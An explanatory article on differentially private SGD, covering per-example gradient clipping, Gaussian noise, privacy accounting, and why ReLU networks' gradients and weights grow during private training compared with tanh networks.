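# Exploding gradients and information loss from per-example clipping in differentially private neural network training

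## How differentially private training clips gradients and adds noise

Differentially private training limits how much any single training example can affect the resulting model. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), modifies ordinary neural-network training by clipping, or shortening, any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and then adding random noise. Clipping discards some of the information in the gradient. This loss of information becomes serious when gradients grow during training, as they tend to in networks whose neurons have no upper limit on their output.

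Practitioners accept some loss because trained models can leak their data. Large language models, for instance, can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Google's report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD from the start. Google prompted it with fragments of roughly a million training samples and detected no memorised continuations, whereas every non-private model in the Gemma family produced some. But VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, against 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size, and Google judged its overall usefulness comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

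### Gradient descent and activation functions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers arriving from the layer below (its pre-activation) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. Its output can grow without limit, while the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), always lies between −1 and 1. ReLU has slope 1 for every positive input, while the slope of tanh is 1 at x = 0 and approaches 0 as x moves away in either direction.

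Training adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, which form a vector θ. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the output layer back to the input. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, and moves θ a small distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales each step. An epoch is the number of steps needed to process as many examples as the training set contains.

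### The privacy guarantee

Differential privacy compares what a procedure does on two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a single record the other lacks. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In private training, M is the whole training run and its output is the trained model. If δ is zero, including one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. A positive δ lets an outcome's probability exceed this limit by up to δ. The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records. In the worst case, a mechanism could expose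 each record with probability δ, exposing δn records on average.

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) gives an equivalent definition in terms of an attacker who sees the output and tries to decide whether a particular record was in the data. If FP is the probability of a false alarm and FN the probability of a miss, then both e^ε·FP + FN and FP + e^ε·FN must be at least 1 − δ. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss at least 86% of true cases. At ε = 8, the inequalities allow almost any miss rate for the same false-alarm rate, though this is a worst-case bound and real attacks may do much worse. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, practitioners usually accept ε up to about 10 in deep learning, while simple database statistics use values below 1. They also warn that some work defines neighbours by replacing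 a record instead of adding or removing one. That guarantee is roughly twice as strong for the same ε, so ε values under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

Achieving the guarantee requires knowing how much a single record can change the output. The sensitivity of a function f is the largest distance between f(D) and f(D′) over all neighbouring pairs. A query that counts records has sensitivity 1, while a query that sums salaries has infinite sensitivity unless the salaries are capped first, because the extra record could hold any number. If the sensitivity is finite, the Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is the sensitivity times a noise multiplier σ. For a single release with ε below 1, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough, or about 9.7 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

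### One step of DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adds noise to each gradient step instead of training normally and adding noise to the final weights. Nobody has a useful, tight bound on how far one example can move a neural network's final weights, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Noisy gradient steps already existed for linear classifiers, where the loss function limits the size of a gradient. A neural network's loss provides no such limit, so Abadi and colleagues imposed one by clipping.

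The algorithm has a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier σ and an expected batch size L. With N training examples, each step runs as follows.

1. Include each example in the batch independently with probability q = L/N. This is Poisson sampling.
2. For each example i in the batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ (the per-example gradient).
3. Replace gᵢ by gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's Euclidean length, or norm.
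4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to every coordinate of the sum independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by L, multiply by η, and subtract the result from θ.

The factor in step 3 is 1 for a gradient of length at most C, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Clipping scales a longer gradient down to length C without changing its direction. With σ = 0 and C = ∞, the algorithm is ordinary SGD.

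Take a model with two parameters, a threshold C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of three examples.

| Example | Gradient | Norm | After clipping | Norm after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 3 | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 0.2). Suppose the noise, which has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, is (−0.6, 0.7). The noisy sum is then (0.3, 0.9), and dividing by 3 gives (0.1, 0.3). With a learning rate of 0.5, the parameters change by (−0.05, −0.15). Clipping reduced example 3's gradient from twenty times the length of example 1's to twice its length. The gradients of examples 2 and 3 differed fivefold in length before clipping and have the same length after it.

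Noise dominates this step because the batch is tiny. The amount of noise added to the sum does not depend on the number of gradients, so a larger batch makes the noise in the average smaller. VaultGemma used σ ≈ 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, which leaves noise of about a millionth of C in each coordinate of the average. Across a billion parameters, the noise vector is still roughly 0.04C long. Since the noise is proportional to C, raising the threshold to clip fewer gradients also makes every update noisier.

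The divisor is the expected batch size L rather than the number of examples drawn, because Poisson sampling yields batches of varying size. As *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026) points out, a batch can even be empty, so the divisor has to be chosen before training. Fixed-size batches suit hardware better but complicate the privacy analysis. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) explains that when the batch size is fixed or known, removing one example from a full batch lets another take its place, so the sum can change by two clipped gradients, or up to 2C.

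### Why each example needs its own bound

Clipping predates DP-SGD. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed it in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* for networks that process sequences, whose gradients sometimes become very large. They pictured the loss as a landscape with a steep wall. An ordinary step taken at the wall moves the parameters far away, while a shorter step in the same direction keeps them nearby, where training can continue. Their rule computes the gradient of the whole mini-batch and scales it down if its norm exceeds a threshold. On MuseData, a collection of polyphonic music, this cut the training loss from 8.25 to 6.54 and the test loss from 7.11 to 7.00. Because training loss also fell, they concluded that clipping helps optimisation rather than reducing overfitting.

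Batch clipping would be nearly useless for privacy. In the example above, the three raw gradients average to (2.10, 2.13), with norm 2.99, and batch clipping at C = 1 shortens this to (0.70, 0.71). Removing example 3 while keeping the divisor at 3 changes the average to (0.10, −0.53), which is too short to be clipped. The result has moved by 1.38, which is more than C. In general, one example can change the batch-clipped average by as much as 2C, however large the batch, because a single huge gradient can reverse its direction. If each example is clipped first, adding or removing one changes the sum by at most C and the average by at most C/L. To hide an example in a batch of 600, batch clipping would therefore need 1,200 times as much noise as per-example clipping.

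Per-example clipping can change the direction of the average gradient, which batch clipping preserves, because it shortens some gradients and leaves others unchanged. In the example, the average turns from about 45° above the horizontal axis to about 13°. Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020), in *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, remark that DP-SGD for this reason misses the benefits that clipping brings to ordinary training.

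Per-example clipping also slows training. Standard software is fast because it computes the batch gradient in one go, without forming the individual gradients that clipping requires. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, put an epoch of DP-SGD at 10 to 30 times the duration of an ordinary one.

### Every step spends privacy budget

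Each noisy step leaks a little information about the batch it uses. Differential privacy composes, so a sequence of private steps is itself private, but with worse parameters. The crudest rule adds up the ε's and δ's of the steps. Processing a noisy gradient after its release causes no further privacy loss, so applying momentum, using a learning-rate schedule and publishing the final weights do not weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not use the data again.

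Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which gives a much tighter bound on total privacy loss. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 1.26 after 100 epochs and 2.55 after 400, compared with 9.34 and 24.22 from the best earlier general theorem. Their main theorem shows that σ of the order of q√(T log(1/δ))/ε is enough to guarantee (ε, δ)-differential privacy, where T is the number of steps. This is consistent with ε roughly doubling when training is four times as long. It also implies that, for fixed q, ε and δ, doubling σ allows about four times as many steps, each with twice the noise.

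These figures depend on random sampling, which hides from an attacker whether a given example took part in a given step. Many training pipelines instead shuffle the data and read through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues found it common to train this way but report the stronger guarantee for random sampling, which they call inaccurate.

Ordinary training can continue until the loss stops improving, but in DP-SGD the experimenter fixes σ, q and the number of steps in advance, and training ends when the privacy budget is used up. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, clipping each layer's gradient at 4. It reached 90%, 95% and 97% test accuracy at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, against 98.3% without privacy. The budget can still allow many steps: VaultGemma took 100,000 at ε ≤ 2 by drawing each batch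 from a vast dataset. However, each step uses the same amount of the budget, even when clipping has removed most of the information in its gradients.

### Two meanings of "exploding gradients"

Pascanu and colleagues used "exploding gradients" to mean sudden surges in the gradient caused by repeated multiplication in backpropagation. During a single backward pass, the error signal is multiplied by one matrix factor per layer or, in a recurrent network, per time step. Fifty factors that each stretch the signal by 10% enlarge it about 117-fold, while fifty that each shrink it by 10% leave about half a percent of it. In a recurrent network, gradients can explode only if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix exceeds 1/γ in absolute value, where γ is the steepest slope of the activation function. For tanh, γ is 1, so a bounded activation function does not by itself prevent the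 surge.

In work on DP-SGD, "exploding gradients" refers to gradients that grow from one training step to the next. Papernot and colleagues reported that activations grow as private training proceeds and that per-example gradient norms grow with them, until clipping removes much of the gradients' information. A network with a single hidden layer has no long product of matrices to blow up, but its gradients can still grow during training as its weights and activations grow.

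## What sets the size of one example's gradient in a ReLU network

The chain rule makes an example's gradient a product that includes activations and weights, so growth in either one makes the gradient that DP-SGD has to clip larger. The shape of the activation function determines whether these factors compound.

In a fully connected network, each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer below. For an input example h₀, layer k multiplies the activations from the layer below by its weight matrix Wₖ to get pre-activations zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁, then applies the activation function φ to get hₖ = φ(zₖ). The network has L weight matrices, where L is the number of layers, not the batch size. The last layer has no activation function. Its pre-activations are the logits, one score per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the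 sum of the exponentials.

### The product formula

The backpropagated error uₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to zₖ. It measures how fast the loss rises as each pre-activation in layer k increases. Now consider the single weight that carries activation hⱼ to neuron i. Increasing it by a tiny amount t raises that neuron's pre-activation by t·hⱼ, and so raises the loss by t·uᵢhⱼ. The derivative is uᵢhⱼ, and the gradient of the whole matrix is the table of all such products. Its squared norm is the sum of uᵢ²hⱼ² over every i and j, which factors into (Σuᵢ²)(Σhⱼ²). Therefore

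‖gradient of Wₖ‖ = ‖uₖ‖ · ‖hₖ₋₁‖.

For example, if u = (0.6, −0.8) and h = (1, 2, 2), their norms are 1 and 3, and the 2 × 3 gradient matrix has norm 1 × 3 = 3. This equality holds only for one example at a time, because a batch gradient averages many such matrices, which can partly cancel.

Goodfellow (2015) used the formula in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* to get every example's gradient norm from one ordinary backward pass. For m examples and n layers of p neurons, backpropagation takes on the order of mnp² operations, and the norms add only about mnp. The same method produces clipped gradients by rescaling each example's backpropagated errors and repeating the last step of backpropagation.

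A bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, behaves like a weight on an input fixed at 1, so its gradient is the backpropagated error itself (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022, *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*). With biases, the squared norm for layer k becomes ‖uₖ‖²(‖hₖ₋₁‖² + 1). DP-SGD compares C with the norm over all layers, which is the square root of the sum of the layers' squared norms. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) uses this to compute the clipping factor one layer at a time.

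Convolutional layers, common in image models, apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so the gradient is the sum of the product tables from all positions. These tables can reinforce or cancel one another, so the equality becomes an upper bound, and the norm is at most the sum of ‖u‖·‖h‖ over positions. Stevens and colleagues derive a similar bound, which multiplies the norm of the layer's input by a quantity that adds up the absolute backpropagated errors across positions.

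### What makes up the backpropagated error

The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of q, the probability the network gives to the correct class. With this loss, the error at the output layer is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The correct class's entry in p − y is −(1 − q), and the other entries are positive and add up to 1 − q, so the norm of p − y is at most √2·(1 − q). This bound is about 0.014 when q is 99%, and it is never more than about 1.41.

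This also limits the gradient norm of the output layer's weights to at most 1.41 times the norm of the activations entering that layer. Papernot and colleagues derive a looser bound of √k times the activation norm for k classes, which is 3.2 times for ten classes. Neither bound limits the size of the activations.

Errors for the lower layers follow from the recursion that Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, take as the starting point of their analysis:

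uₖ = φ′(zₖ) ⊙ (Wₖ₊₁ᵀ uₖ₊₁),

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Going down one layer means multiplying the error by the transposed weights above and then by the slope at each neuron. By the time it reaches layer k, the error contains p − y, every weight matrix above k and every slope in between. For ReLU and tanh, whose slopes never exceed 1, the norm of uₖ is at most the norm of p − y times the largest stretch that each of those weight matrices can produce.

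Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot (2023), in *Losing Less*, list the same factors for private training and note that the last weight matrix contributes to the gradient of every layer. Their upper bound for the second-to-last layer adds the norms of the output error, the last weight matrix and the activations, but it should multiply them. With norms of 1, 10 and 10, the sum is 21, but the gradient norm can reach 100.

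At each step, all examples pass through the same weights, so their gradients differ in length because their activations, slopes and output errors differ. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) argues that in networks with careful initialisation and normalised activations, the final layer accounts for most of the variation between examples. That fits the range of the output error p − y, which can be a hundred times larger for a badly misclassified example than for an easy one. Without normalisation, differences in activation norm can add to the variation.

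### Why ReLU passes growth on

For any α > 0, ReLU(αx) = α·ReLU(x), and the slope at αx is the same as at x. In an L-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight matrix by α therefore multiplies the activations leaving layer 1 by α, those leaving layer 2 by α², and the output by α^L. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes this property as L-homogeneity.

If we hold the output error fixed for now, the error reaching layer k in the backward pass grows by α^(L−k), because it has passed through L − k weight matrices, each scaled by α. The activations entering layer k have grown by α^(k−1). The gradient of layer k's weights is the product of the two, so it grows by α^(L−1) at every layer.

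A network with one neuron per layer, four weight layers, an input of 1, an output error of 1 and every weight equal to 1 makes this concrete. Each weight's gradient is then 1. Raising all the weights to 1.5 gives:

| Weight layer | Activation entering | Backpropagated error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1 | 3.38 |

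When the weights in all four layers grow by 50%, each layer's weight gradient becomes about 3.4 times as long and the output becomes 5.1 times as large. The gradient grows because of the larger error in the lower layers and the larger activations in the upper layers. This effect increases quickly with depth, and in a network with ten weight layers, the same 50% growth would lengthen each gradient 38-fold.

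Huang, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-wise Conditioning Analysis in Exploring the Learning Dynamics of DNNs*, prove the general version, in which each layer's weights grow by their own factor. The gradient of one layer's weights then grows by the product of all the other layers' factors, times any change in the output error. They add that this growth can sustain itself, because an oversized gradient produces a large update, which enlarges the weights and makes the next gradient larger.

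In practice the output error changes, because the logits have grown 5.1-fold. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit starts 1 above the wrong one. Scaling then raises the correct class's probability from 0.73 to 0.994, which cuts the output error to about 2% of its former size and each weight gradient to 8%, despite the factor of 3.4. If the correct logit starts 1 below the wrong one, the output error rises by 36% and each gradient grows 4.6-fold. If the two examples activate the network equally strongly, the second gradient starts 2.7 times as long as the first and ends 158 times as long. Larger weights therefore lengthen the gradients of misclassified examples in particular. Cross-entropy limits this effect because the output error cannot exceed 1.41, whereas with a squared-error loss on the logits, the output error would grow along with them.

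Homogeneity also gives a lower bound on the gradient norm. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* recalls an identity for cross-entropy in which the inner product of the gradient with the weights equals L, the number of layers, times the inner product of p − y with the logits. For a confident mistake, the inner product of p − y with the logits is close to the gap between the winning logit and the correct one. The gradient norm must then be at least about L times that gap, divided by the norm of all the weights. With four layers, a gap of 10 and a weight norm of 20, the gradient norm is at least about 2. Scaling the weights by α also multiplies this lower bound by α^(L−1).

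Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, show that multiplying each layer's weights by a positive factor scales the output by the product of the factors, provided each layer's biases are multiplied by the product of the factors up to and including that layer. If the biases are left unchanged, the scaling is only approximate. When the factors multiply to 1 and the biases are rescaled this way, the network computes the same function, but its gradients change. In a two-layer network, doubling W₁ and halving W₂ halves the gradient of W₁ and doubles that of W₂. If both gradients initially have norm 1, their combined norm rises from 1.41 to 2.06. A clipping threshold of 1.5 would therefore clip the combined gradient only after the rescaling, although the network's predictions are the same.

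### What tanh limits, and what it leaves free

A tanh neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, so the activation norm of a layer of n tanh neurons cannot exceed √n. This limit is 5.7 for the last hidden layer of the MNIST network that Papernot and colleagues used, which has 32 neurons. The output layer's gradient norm for one example, including biases, therefore cannot exceed 1.41·√33, or about 8.1, at any point in training. A ReLU layer of the same size has no such limit. Tanh networks still need clipping, though, because 8.1 is well above a typical threshold of 1.

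The backward pass changes too. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), is down to 0.42 at x = 1, 0.07 at x = 2 and 0.01 at x = 3. As a neuron's input moves into the flat part of the curve, the neuron saturates and passes back less and less of the error. The same four-weight network, again with an input and output error of 1, gives these gradients:

| Weight layer | ReLU, weights 1 | ReLU, weights 1.5 | tanh, weights 1 | tanh, weights 1.5 |
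|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.38 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.38 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.38 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.38 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Whole network | 2 | 6.75 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

With tanh, the whole gradient grows by 18% instead of 238%. Nearly all of it is in the last layer, and the first layer's gradient falls to about a fifth of its former size. With weights of 5, the ReLU gradient would have norm 250, while the tanh gradient would have norm 1 and the third layer's share of it would be below 0.001.

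Saturation prevents explosion by making the gradient vanish in the lower layers, which then learn slowly or not at all. Glorot and Bengio observed this in non-private training of networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The first tanh layer saturated, then the second, and so on upward, and they could not explain why. By the end of training, most activations in the lower layers were near −1, 0 or 1.

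Glorot and colleagues note that gradients flow well along the paths of active neurons in a ReLU network, because the slope there is exactly 1. In their non-private tests without pre-training, ReLU networks with three hidden layers misclassified 32.6% of distorted handwritten characters, compared with 36.5% for tanh networks. They also expected that unbounded activations could cause numerical problems, so they added a penalty on activation size.

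Tanh does not limit the weights, the pre-activations (weighted sums that grow with the weights), or the logits (which pass through no activation function). Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot point out that when activations are bounded, the weights are the only factors in the gradient formula that can grow without limit. They report that the weights, pre-activations and logits all explode under DP-SGD even with tanh.

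Large weights do not always saturate a tanh neuron, because its input may be small. If the tanh network with weights of 5 receives an input of 0.01 instead of 1, its lower neurons stay on the steep part of the curve, and the error reaching the first layer is about 34 times the output error. The first weight's gradient is only 0.34 because the error is multiplied by the input, but a bias in that layer would have a gradient of 34.

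### Why a slope of 1 does not cause the explosion

Where ReLU's slope is 1, it leaves the error unchanged, while tanh shrinks it. Neither function's slope ever exceeds 1, so any growth in the error during backpropagation must come from the weights. The eigenvalue condition from Pascanu and colleagues is therefore the same for both functions. With the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, gradients could explode only if the weight matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeded 4.

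ReLU blocks much of the error. Glorot and colleagues found that about half of the hidden neurons output zero after a standard random initialisation, and these neurons pass no error back. If random weights have variance v/n in layers of n neurons, the squared norm of the error changes on average by a factor of v/2 per layer. It stays level at v = 2, while at v = 1 the norm itself shrinks about a thousandfold over 20 layers. In a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST, Huang and colleagues found that under one common initialisation, layer inputs shrank exponentially in the forward pass and errors shrank in the backward pass. Changing only the size of the weights, to He initialisation's v = 2, kept both stable.

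Tanh networks show the same dependence on the weights. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) studied randomly initialised tanh networks 64 neurons wide. At one setting of the weight variance, the median squared norm of the error 96 layers below the output was 8% of its value at the output. At a slightly larger variance, it was 83%.

*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) derives a worst-case bound on the gradient norm. If each of D layers can stretch its input by at most a factor K, the bound grows like K^D when K is above 1. When K is below 1, the output hardly depends on the input and training nearly fails. At K = 1, in networks without biases, the bound grows only like √D. The result covers ReLU, whose slope of 1 does not cause exponential growth as long as the weights cannot stretch the signal.

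The remaining difference between ReLU and tanh is in the forward pass, where ReLU activations can grow with the weights. A capped ReLU, which rises with slope 1 from zero and goes flat at height a, isolates this effect. It is identical to ReLU below the cap, but a layer of n neurons cannot have an activation norm above a√n. Above the cap the slope is zero, so the neuron passes back no error, which is a harsher form of the saturation in tanh. In *Exploring Machine Learning Privacy/Utility trade-off from a hyperparameters Lens*, Arous, Guesmi and colleagues (2023) trained private networks with caps of 2, 3 and 4 on three image datasets.

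## Why gradients grow when training is private

In ordinary training, gradients usually shrink as the network fits its data. *DC-SGD* (2025), a paper on adjusting the clipping threshold during training, reports that the average gradient norm of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, typically falls under plain SGD. In many private runs, the gradient norm rises instead. There are three main explanations, and all could be true at once: noise accumulates in the weights, clipped steps are too short to correct the errors that noise causes, and the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the logits up. Experiments directly support the first two, while the third is still largely conjecture.

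### Activations, weights and logits during training

The first observation came from Papernot and colleagues, who trained a small convolutional network on MNIST using ReLU with plain SGD, ReLU with DP-SGD, and tanh with DP-SGD. They recorded the norm of the first layer's activations on test images. With ReLU, the norm grew to about three times as large under DP-SGD as under plain SGD. With tanh and DP-SGD, it stayed close to that of the non-private ReLU network. They saw the same pattern on their other datasets but published only the MNIST plot.

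The pixels entering the first layer do not change during training, so its activations can grow only if its weights and biases change. A threefold rise under ReLU therefore suggests that the weights grew or became more aligned with patterns in the images. Papernot and colleagues did not plot the weights or the gradients. Their claim that larger activations increased the gradient norms and made clipping discard more follows from the product formula (a layer's gradient norm is its backpropagated error times its incoming activations), not from a measurement. The flat tanh curve does not show whether the weights grew, because tanh activations stay between −1 and 1 however large the weights become.

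Three years later, Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot trained tanh networks with DP-SGD and cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and MNIST. They plotted the norms of the weights, pre-activations and logits after every epoch, and all three grew. On CIFAR-10, the axis for the logit norm runs from 2 to 12. Their histograms of per-example gradient norms extend to 100, compared with a clipping threshold of 0.1.

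Both curves in each of their plots come from private training, one with cross-entropy and one with a replacement loss, so the plots show growth under DP-SGD but not that the same network would have grown less without privacy. Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) make that comparison for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Inference and Interference*. At the end of training, the weight norm was 86 for their non-private models and 142 for their private models at ε = 1.

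### How far noise alone moves the weights

Suppose every gradient were zero, so DP-SGD added only noise. In one step, each coordinate of the average gradient receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/B, where B is the batch size. The update multiplies this noise by the learning rate η, so each weight changes by a random amount with standard deviation ησC/B. The noise is independent across steps, so the variances add, and after T steps the weight's total change has standard deviation √T·ησC/B.

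Momentum increases the drift. An optimiser with momentum μ keeps a running sum of gradients, multiplies the old sum by μ at each step, adds the new gradient, and moves the weights along the result. A noise draw z therefore moves a weight by ηz at once, by μηz in the next step, by μ²ηz in the one after, and by ηz/(1 − μ) in total. The drift per weight becomes

√T · ησC/B · 1/(1 − μ).

This slightly overstates the drift because the last few draws have not yet had their full effect, but the error is below 1% for runs of at least 1,000 steps at μ = 0.9.

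For CIFAR-10, Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot trained for 30 epochs with a learning rate of 1, momentum μ = 0.9, noise multiplier σ = 1.54, clipping norm C = 0.1 and a batch size of 1,024. With 50,000 training images, that makes about 1,465 steps. Each step's noise moves a weight by about 0.00015. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of steps, about 38, and by 10 for momentum gives a drift of about 0.058 per weight. Their network has about 550,000 weights, so the whole weight vector drifts by about 0.058 × √550,000, or 43.

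Under PyTorch's default initialisation, this network's weights start with a norm of about 14. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the starting weights, so the squared lengths of the two roughly add, and noise alone would bring the norm to about 45. This estimate ignores the movement caused by the clipped gradients, which could add to the drift or undo some of it.

The same calculation for single layers can be roughly checked against the weight norms that Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot plot. They publish these norms only as curves, so the last column below gives the highest value marked on each axis, which should be near the largest norm plotted.

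| CIFAR-10 layer | Weights | Norm at start | Norm at end, noise only | Top of plotted axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 864 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Second | 9,216 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Third | 18,432 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Last | 1,280 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5 |

Noise alone accounts for roughly all of the growth in the first three layers, but only about a third in the last layer, which produces the logits. Fashion-MNIST gives a similar result. Its noise-only estimates for the second and third layers are 13 and 19, near the ends of the axes at 14 and 20, but the estimate for the last layer is only 3 on an axis that ends at 12. MNIST fits less well. Its axes run as high as those for Fashion-MNIST, but noise alone would bring the second and third layers only to 8 and 11, so something else must have contributed if the curves fill the axes.

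The formula can also be checked on ResNet-18, which is twenty times as large. Watson and colleagues trained it without momentum for 30 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.5, a batch size of 1,024, C = 1 and σ = 2.4. The formula gives a drift of 0.045 per weight, or about 149 over 11 million weights, close to the measured norm of 142. The match is partly luck, because the estimate leaves out the starting weights. If their norm was near the 86 of the non-private models, including them would raise the estimate to 172, about a fifth too high. Even so, the noise is large enough to explain why the private model's norm was so much larger than that of the non-private models. When Watson and colleagues removed the smallest weights before training, so that fewer weights received noise, the private model's norm fell to 100.

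Drift also changes how much a layer shrinks or amplifies signals. In a ReLU network with random weights, signals keep their size when v, the weight variance times the number of inputs per neuron, equals 2. In the CIFAR-10 network, each neuron in the sixth convolutional layer has 1,152 inputs, and noise alone raises the layer's v from 1/3 to about 4.1. With ReLU, the layer would go from shrinking a signal's squared norm about sixfold to doubling it. Noise with no preferred direction can therefore lengthen gradients by increasing both the activations and the backpropagated errors.

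Stronger privacy makes the drift larger. Abadi and colleagues proved that a suitable σ is proportional to (B/N)·√(T log(1/δ))/ε for N training examples. Substituting this into the drift formula cancels the batch size, so the drift is proportional to ηCT√(log(1/δ))/(Nε). For the same number of steps, halving ε doubles the drift and doubling the dataset halves it. A larger batch reduces the drift only if it allows fewer steps.

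### Errors that clipped steps fail to correct

Many non-private training methods also involve noise, but the gradient usually corrects for it. If noise moves the weights to a point with higher loss, the gradient there tends to be larger and pulls them back harder. Watson and colleagues argue that clipping removes this correction, and they tested clipping and noise separately.

In a short experiment, Watson and colleagues took five steps on a fixed batch of 128 images with plain SGD, SGD with clipping only, SGD with noise only, and DP-SGD. When they started from a freshly initialised network, the runs with noise had low gradient norms, which they took as a sign that these runs had not yet found a region where the loss falls quickly. When they started from a network already trained for ten epochs with SGD, all three modified methods had larger gradient norms than plain SGD, and the norms were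 largest for DP-SGD and clipping alone. The gradient norm, averaged over batches of 128, was also larger for DP-SGD than for SGD over full training runs.

Five steps are too few for much noise to build up in the weights, so the second result suggests that clipping has an effect that does not depend on drift. A clipped run may stay at a higher loss than SGD, where gradients are larger. The gradient norms in the full runs are also computed on batches, and these can differ from the per-example norms that DP-SGD compares with C.

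The effects of noise and clipping are easier to tell apart in longer runs. Watson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with noise at σ = 2.4 but no clipping, and it reached the same final test accuracy as plain SGD. Clipping at C = 1 without noise slowed progress markedly once gradient norms rose after the first few epochs. The researchers also divided training into two phases and used SGD or DP-SGD in each. Networks that finished with SGD reached similarly low losses whether they began with SGD or DP-SGD. When networks switched from SGD to DP-SGD, their loss rose to about the level of networks trained with DP-SGD throughout, so private training can undo a good solution.

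Noise can plausibly push the weights away from a good solution because clipping limits how far the gradients can move them toward it. In ResNet-18 at these settings, the noise vector in the average gradient is about 7.8C long, where C is the clipping threshold, while the average of the clipped gradients is at most C long. Suppose the weights are a distance D from a good solution and every clipped gradient points straight at it. With a learning rate of η = 0.5 and C = 1, the clipped gradients move the weights at most 0.5 closer per step, while the noise moves them about 3.9 in an almost perpendicular direction. The expected squared distance after the step is (D − 0.5)² + 3.9², which is smaller than D² only if D is more than about 15. Without clipping, an average gradient of length 10 would move the weights 5 closer per step, and with the same noise the expected squared distance would shrink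 whenever D was more than about 4.

Watson and colleagues moved a trained model 15 units in each of 100 random directions, and the loss rose rapidly. The loss stayed almost flat along the line to another trained model 15 units away. Good solutions form a thin set in a space of millions of dimensions, and almost every random direction leads away from it.

Clipping alone can also lengthen the gradients of particular examples. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports this effect on MNIST after the number of training images of the digit 8 was cut from 5,851 to 500. With neither clipping nor noise, the norm of the average gradient for the 8s in a batch started at 12, against less than 3 for the other digits, and all fell below 1 within ten epochs. With clipping at 1 but no noise, the norm for the 8s started at 116 and took 50 epochs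 to drop below 20. These are norms of averages over the two or three 8s in a typical batch, so single images could have had longer gradients.

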